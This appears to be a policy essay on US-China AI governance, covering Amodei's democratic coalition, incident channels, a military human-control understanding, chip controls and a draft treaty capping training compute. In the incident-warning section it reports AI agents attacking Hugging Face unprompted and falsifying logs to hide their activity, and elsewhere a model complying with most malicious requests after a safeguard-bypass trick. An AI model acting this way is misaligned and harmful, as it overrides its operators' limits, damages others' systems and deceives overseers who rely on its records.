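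Amodei's coalition could restrain the American government most in its domestic policy. The safeguards he wants include a ban on using fully autonomous weapons against Americans and an end to the government's bulk purchase of personal data for surveillance. If membership depended on such rules, allies would have a reason to object when the United States broke them. But he also says every country would keep full authority over its own affairs, and members could hardly expel the country that designs most of their chips, so the restraint would depend mainly on whether Congress made the safeguards law.

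His rule on sharing covers chips and chipmaking equipment but does not mention finished models, so it might not have prevented the order of June 2026. A country with plenty of chips could train its own models only if it had the money and researchers.

A duty to consult members before cutting off their access would have addressed that case directly, as would an agreed list of emergencies that justify a cutoff. Either would limit the United States less than a veto would, but more than anything in Pax Silica does. As in postwar Europe, the United States needs things that only willing partners can give, now Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. This gives the partners some bargaining power, though Taiwan also depends on American protection.

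A rule that let allies delay or expose American decisions might also reassure China. Belfield's argument that a joint project would be less frightening depends on allies having this power. If allies learned of American decisions only after they were made, an adversary would have little reason to feel safer.

### Dangers outside the coalition

Even a coalition that bound its leader well would leave much of the world outside. *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (Ryan, 2026), a reply to Amodei's June essay, argues that a biological weapon designed with AI, or an AI system out of control, would threaten people whether or not their governments belonged to the coalition. Ryan also argues that inspectors need access to the places where the danger is, which may not be where trust already exists, and that countries will resist rules they had no part in writing. Many developing countries have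 weak health systems and poor cyber defences, yet they appear in Amodei's plan mainly as recipients of benefits.

Some of Anthropic's own evidence supports Ryan. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese AI companies had published any safety test results as of 2025. It also cites an American government test in which one of DeepSeek's models complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Anthropic takes this as a reason to keep China behind. But if Chinese models are only months behind, their safety matters to everyone. A coalition's rules would not apply to them, and denying China chips would not make them safer to use, though it might weaken them.

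Ryan's alternative has problems too. He points to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors as institutions built for rivals as well as friends, but that treaty mainly restricted countries other than the rivals. He acknowledges that talks on inspecting biological facilities collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, and concludes that governments should start designing AI inspections early. He also wants a body with authority beyond any one coalition to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them if necessary. The great powers would have to accept that authority, and the Baruch Plan failed partly over the same demand.

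Chinese state media object to the coalition for a different reason. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Communist Party, calling Amodei's September plan an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". The criticism is only partly fair, because the plan includes coordination with authoritarian governments. But China could be joining rules that others had already written, and the export controls would remain.

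Supporters of a coalition can reply that small groups often write rules that others later accept. A few like-minded governments can agree faster than the whole United Nations and show that the rules work. Twenty-three governments negotiated the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade in 1947, and China later accepted strict terms to join its successor, the WTO. Chips might give a coalition more lasting influence than trade did. Members could refuse to sell the next generation to a country that broke its promises, although they could not take back the models it had already trained.

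China was much weaker when it accepted those trade terms, and today it can offer other countries an organisation of its own. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which China also joined, is a closer precedent because it deals with a dangerous technology. But the Soviet Union was one of the seven countries that started it in the 1970s, so the main rival of the time helped to write the rules.

The evidence is mixed for Anthropic's claim that a larger lead would make China easier to deal with. China's entry to the WTO supports it, but the Soviet Union accepted limits on its missiles only once it had roughly caught up. A country that is behind has much more reason to accept conditions in exchange for help catching up than to accept limits that keep it behind. Offering China chips in return for accepting safety rules would resemble the WTO bargain. Amodei's "entente" would require more of adversaries,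 who would get the benefits of AI only if they gave up competing for the lead.

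## What could bind the United States and China on AI

Amodei puts coordination with China last in his plan, but the US and Chinese governments have already begun to talk. They could stop at talking, or go on to warn each other when something goes wrong, accept reciprocal limits on what they build or do, and eventually develop frontier AI jointly. Each step would require them to give up more secrecy or freedom. By early December 2026 they had agreed to talk and to exchange warnings, and had reached one informal understanding about military use of AI.

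| Step | What each side gives up | Position on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Talking | A little information about its worries and methods | A dialogue set up in September |
| Warning of incidents | Some secrecy about its own failures | A channel agreed in September, with no public definition of an incident |
| Reciprocal limits | Freedom to build or use certain systems | An unwritten understanding on military decisions; no limit on development |
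| Pooling | Sole control of its most capable systems | No known negotiations |

### Talking about risks

The Biden administration held official talks on AI with China in May 2024, and more than two years passed without another round. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls the gap remarkable, given how fast AI was advancing and how often it was causing incidents. Xiao argues for practical cooperation alongside competition. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to resume talks (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

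The United States and China settled the form of their AI talks during Xi's state visit to Washington in September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents both governments' announcements. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the technology's "risks and benefits", with the next meeting to take place "by November 2026", and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese government used almost the same sentences but wrote "AI" throughout and put the next exchange "in November 2026". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese text did not mention this agreement.

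Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, who already run the two countries' trade talks, lead the AI dialogue. They held a first session in September, according to the Chinese commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

The dialogue commits neither side to any rule. On the morning of the summit, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that China felt the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Xi's public remarks suggest otherwise, since he called for safeguards during the visit, as The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported.

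Talks can still be useful without rules. In a speech on 10 November, covered in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. A government can describe how it tests for dangerous behaviour without handing over a model, so this exchange carries little risk. Each country also benefits if the other's companies catch dangerous faults early.

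Bessent said the Shenzhen summit that month would advance the dialogue. Trump and Xi discussed AI there on 19 November, and the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation. But neither government seems to have announced a separate session of the dialogue by 4 December. The two leaders were due to meet again in Miami in December.

Some observers think talking mainly helps China. Kuo Yu-jen, who directs a Taiwanese research institute on China, said in *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) that Xi's goal was to "keep dragging things out and keep talking". Delay would favour China if the United States relaxed its chip controls in the meantime, but in November the United States tightened them.

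### Warning each other of incidents

An incident channel requires more of a government, which has to admit that something under its authority has gone wrong. Without that admission, one country could mistake another's accident for an attack. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face unprompted in July, Australia said that an OpenAI agent had also breached a government health data portal. If such agents got into important Chinese systems, the Chinese government could not easily tell whether the United States had sent them. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wrote that it is unclear how either government would convince the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

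The September announcements left most details open, including which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Experts told VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, what the channel would need to work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first need to require their own large AI companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling the other country, and probably assign technical staff to the job. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents from deliberate attacks that use AI, and thought that anything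 affecting the command of nuclear weapons should quickly reach the two leaders.

Even with a working channel, one government might not believe the other's claim that an attack was an accident, because a government that had ordered the attack could say the same. An honest government would therefore need to offer evidence. The most useful evidence would be records of what the agents did, but these might expose weaknesses in a company's security or the methods behind its models. In the Hugging Face case, the agents tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, so the American government might not have known at first what to report. Triolo expects the channel to last only if the two sides can protect the sensitive information that passes through it.

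The two countries' armed forces already hold talks of this kind about ships and aircraft. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters. These talks continued while the governments quarrelled over trade and technology. But the armed forces were making slow progress on a memorandum about preventing accidents, partly because American officials disagreed among themselves.

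By 4 December, there was no public sign that the AI channel was operating. A country that abandoned it would lose early warnings and a way to explain itself in a crisis, but could still build whatever it liked.

### A promise about military decisions

The closest the two governments have come to a limit on AI is an understanding reached in Shenzhen, which Bessent described on American television the next day, 20 November. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. VOA points out that no written statement released after the talks included this. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports Xi saying only that the two countries should work together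 to ensure that AI "always remains under human control".

Bessent also gave a narrower version in the same interview, in which the leaders agreed that "no major military operation" should start without a human being involved. A rule covering every military decision would apply to a drone choosing a target or a missile defence firing at an incoming rocket. The narrower rule might allow both without further human involvement once a commander had approved the wider operation. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained which operations count as major, how much a person must do, or how anyone would monitor compliance.

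Monitoring would be very hard because satellite images can show missile silos but not whether an officer made the decision to strike or simply accepted a computer's recommendation. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, another Washington research institute, told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI to speed up its decisions so that it can act before its opponents. He agreed with the principle behind the understanding because, without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's advice.

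Each leader has his own reason to keep part of this promise, though, since neither wants to lose control of his armed forces. The promise is therefore most credible for the gravest decisions. Xi and Joe Biden agreed in 2024 that humans must control any decision to fire nuclear weapons, but little further cooperation followed, according to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. The Shenzhen understanding would go well beyond that commitment if both governments wrote it down and defined its terms. For now it is only a promise, and a government that broke it in secret would lose very little.

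### Chip controls in the same week

On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule that took effect on the day Trump and Xi met. It increased scrutiny of processor exports to several countries and restricted Chinese companies' renting of advanced chips in data centres abroad, which had been an important way around the earlier controls. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, the Treasury, which leads the talks with China, wrote the rule with the National Security Council.

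China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Trump was not ready to offer much in exchange. At a press conference on 20 November, he said the two countries could work together on safeguards, but also that "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). He would consider selling China only older chips, and conceded that China would develop its own if the United States refused to supply it. In Shenzhen he had also rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

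Cui Fan, a professor of trade in Beijing, told Global Times that the United States seems to want the two countries to manage risks together while it keeps its technological advantage. This is a fair summary of American policy, and Bessent said much the same when he called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The two aims are compatible, since the United States combined export controls with arms treaties during the Cold War.

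The chip controls give the United States less bargaining power than they might. The United States will not sell China its best chips even if China accepts safety rules, and a restriction that stays in place regardless gives China no reason to change its behaviour. The most advanced chip that China can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, and Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering very few while they tried to build their own. Threatening to withhold the H200 would therefore not achieve much.

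### Whether cooperation would serve both states

Limits on development would require both countries to give up far more than any agreement they have made so far, so each would have to believe that it gains more by stopping than by racing. In *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that both would gain more by stopping, because rushing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before competitors does not serve a powerful state's own interests. AGI usually means AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work.

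The argument against an AI race has three parts. First, a race would greatly increase the risk of catastrophe, because companies would have less time for safety research and a nuclear-armed state might act rashly if it expected to lose. Second, winning would be worth less than people suppose, since it is doubtful that the winner could completely dominate the losers. Third, cooperation, perhaps backed by carefully designed deterrence, could provide most of the benefits expected from a race, at much lower risk. Each state would be cooperating out of self-interest, so the argument does not depend on goodwill.

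Some analysts doubt that governments see their interests this way. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology at the US National Security Council, argues that the United States is ahead in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If China believes that, it has little reason to accept second place. McGuire thinks current relations may not allow much more than the modest results of September, though he still sees value in talks that help both governments understand the risks. Chan considers an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also suggests that Trump was more willing to approve the talks because he was confident in the American lead. That lead may therefore encourage the United States to talk but China to hold out.

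A hypothetical calculation shows how the two arguments fit together. Suppose the winner of a race gets 10 and the loser nothing, two cooperating states divide the 10, and each state would lose 50 in an AI catastrophe. Suppose also that the risk of catastrophe is 2 per cent if they race and 1 per cent if they cooperate.

If the United States thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, a race is worth about 5.9 to it (0.98 × 7 − 0.02 × 50). It will therefore want at least 6.4 of the 10 in any deal. If China puts its chances at 30 per cent, it will settle for about 2.5, and agreement is easy. But if China puts its chances at 50 per cent, it will want at least 4.4. The two demands then add up to more than 10, so no division satisfies both.

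If racing instead carries a 20 per cent risk and cooperating 5 per cent, racing has a negative value for both countries, even on China's hopeful view of its chances, and any division of the 10 is better than a race. Disagreement about who would win, which can prevent a deal when the danger seems small, therefore hardly matters when the danger seems large. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case depends heavily on how dangerous a race is, and on whether leaders in both countries believe it is dangerous. Trump calls AI "almost completely good" and does not appear to believe that a race is dangerous.

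China also has reason to distrust terms that the United States proposes. Before the September summit, Chinese commentators said that the Americans wanted talks out of fear of losing the race and would tighten their controls anyway (Asia Times 2026). The United States did tighten them within two months. Zhu Feng, a professor of international relations in Nanjing, called the Shenzhen meeting the friendliest of the year but said it would not change the American choice to compete with China. A Chinese official who expects the United States to preserve its lead could reasonably suspect that a limit on development is another way of doing so.

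Official Chinese statements nonetheless favour cooperation. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, called the AI dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" and said the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, warned against an "AI Iron Curtain" that would divide the technology into rival spheres, the South China Morning Post reported. A research centre at Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. These statements are weak evidence of what China would accept. China gives up nothing by making them, and a country that is behind benefits from opposing technological barriers whether or not it would accept limits on its own companies. A better test would be whether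 China let foreign monitors into its data centres, but none of these statements includes such an offer.

### A draft treaty against superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed draft of what such limits might look like. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The draft assumes that the parties do not trust one another.

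The United States and China would lead a coalition of states through an executive council, and a technical body would do the monitoring. Members would ban any AI training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Training OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, probably took about twenty times that many, so the ban would stop all training at the frontier. Somewhat smaller projects could go ahead under monitoring, and people could keep using existing AI systems that are safe.

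Verification would start with chips. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors would have to be in a monitored facility, and members would also track newly made chips. Monitors would check what the chips were doing, because the same chips can run an existing model or train a new one. The draft would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. Members could respond to violations with measures ranging from economic pressure to, as a last resort, force.

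This design answers one of China's worries. Both countries would face the same ceiling, and China would help run the institution that enforces it. The United States could no longer use its larger stock of chips to train better models, though it would keep the better models it already had. A cap on training also limits something that monitors can count, as the missile treaties did. Large data centres are hard to hide because they need special buildings and a lot of electricity.

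The draft also restricts research, because better training methods could weaken a limit on compute by getting more out of each operation, much as extra warheads weakened the launcher limits of 1972. The ban on research would be much harder to check. Research needs only a few people and ordinary computers, and much of it looks like other computer science. Monitors looking for it would also see commercial and military work that neither country wants to reveal.

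Enforcement would work best against states other than the United States and China. A small country that built a secret data centre would face pressure from both. If one of the two cheated, only the other could do much about it, and any use of force would risk a war between nuclear powers. The Baruch Plan's penalties had the same weakness. The two countries would therefore have to rely on detecting violations early enough for the other side to resume its own development.

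Scher and colleagues believed their proposed agreement would be enough to prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it then, but acknowledged that advances in AI could make it less effective. They also wrote that the political will for it did not yet exist. A year later, neither the United States nor China had proposed anything like it.

### How the limits would end

The draft is meant to stay in force until AI development can proceed without the dangers the draft lists, so someone has to decide when that point has been reached. That decision matters from the start, because a state will be reluctant to stop if it expects to be worse off when development resumes.

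If governments set a date for the halt to end, each would spend the halt preparing for that date by making better chips, building power stations and training researchers as far as the rules allowed. The country that expected to restart faster would look forward to the date, and the other would have a reason to break the halt before then. Fearon's commitment problem therefore applies to chips as well as armies.

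The council could instead lift the limits once researchers showed that they could control more capable systems. That makes more sense than lifting them on a fixed date, but evidence about safety is rarely conclusive, and the country that expected to win a renewed race would be tempted to find it convincing. Requiring both countries to agree would protect the weaker side, but it would also let either government prolong the halt for reasons unrelated to safety.

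A third possibility is to lift the limits only for a joint project, so that neither country could build superintelligence alone. This would prevent a renewed race, which is the main reason to fear the end of a halt. But while each government still suspected the other of wanting to dominate it, the two would have to agree in advance on where the computers would be, who could give the system instructions and whether anyone could use it for military purposes.

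Belfield rejects joint development with China partly because of the risk of theft, which would continue after the project succeeded. Spreading the facilities among several countries, as the Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed for nuclear plants, would give less protection for AI, because anyone who can copy a trained model can take the whole product. Chips that work only with both governments' approval would give each government control over training, but would not protect the finished model once someone had copied it to other chips.

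### Where limits turn into binding

The steps the two governments have taken so far require only reciprocity. If one country hides its incidents, it can expect the other to do the same, and neither needs a say in how the other runs its laboratories. A written version of the Shenzhen understanding would also require only reciprocity, especially if it began with narrow cases such as nuclear command, where each government wants human control anyway.

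A cap on training also resembles a reciprocal limit, since it forbids one activity and leaves each country otherwise free, but it would need frequent revision. Missiles changed slowly enough for a treaty with fixed numbers to remain useful for years. AI methods improve so fast that a fixed cap would soon permit systems it was meant to prevent. Someone would have to lower the threshold, decide which research to forbid and approve new ways of monitoring. If both governments had to agree on those decisions, each would have a regular say in what the other country's companies could do. That would be binding in the full sense, and it goes far beyond anything the United States accepted from the Soviet Union. It would also risk deadlock whenever the two governments disagreed.

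If the United States and China agree only to limit AI, each gets only the other's restraint in return, which it may value less once it thinks it can win. Pooling their work in a joint project would also give each access to the most capable AI and the wealth from it, and a state would risk losing both by leaving. But this would be a weak reason to stay if a partner could leave with a copy of the model.

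The two countries could pool less sensitive work much sooner, such as developing tests for dangerous behaviour or sensors that track how a data centre uses its chips without showing what it is working on. Either project would reveal far less than a shared model would, and the sensors would make a later cap on training easier to verify. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described on 10 November would be a natural place to start.
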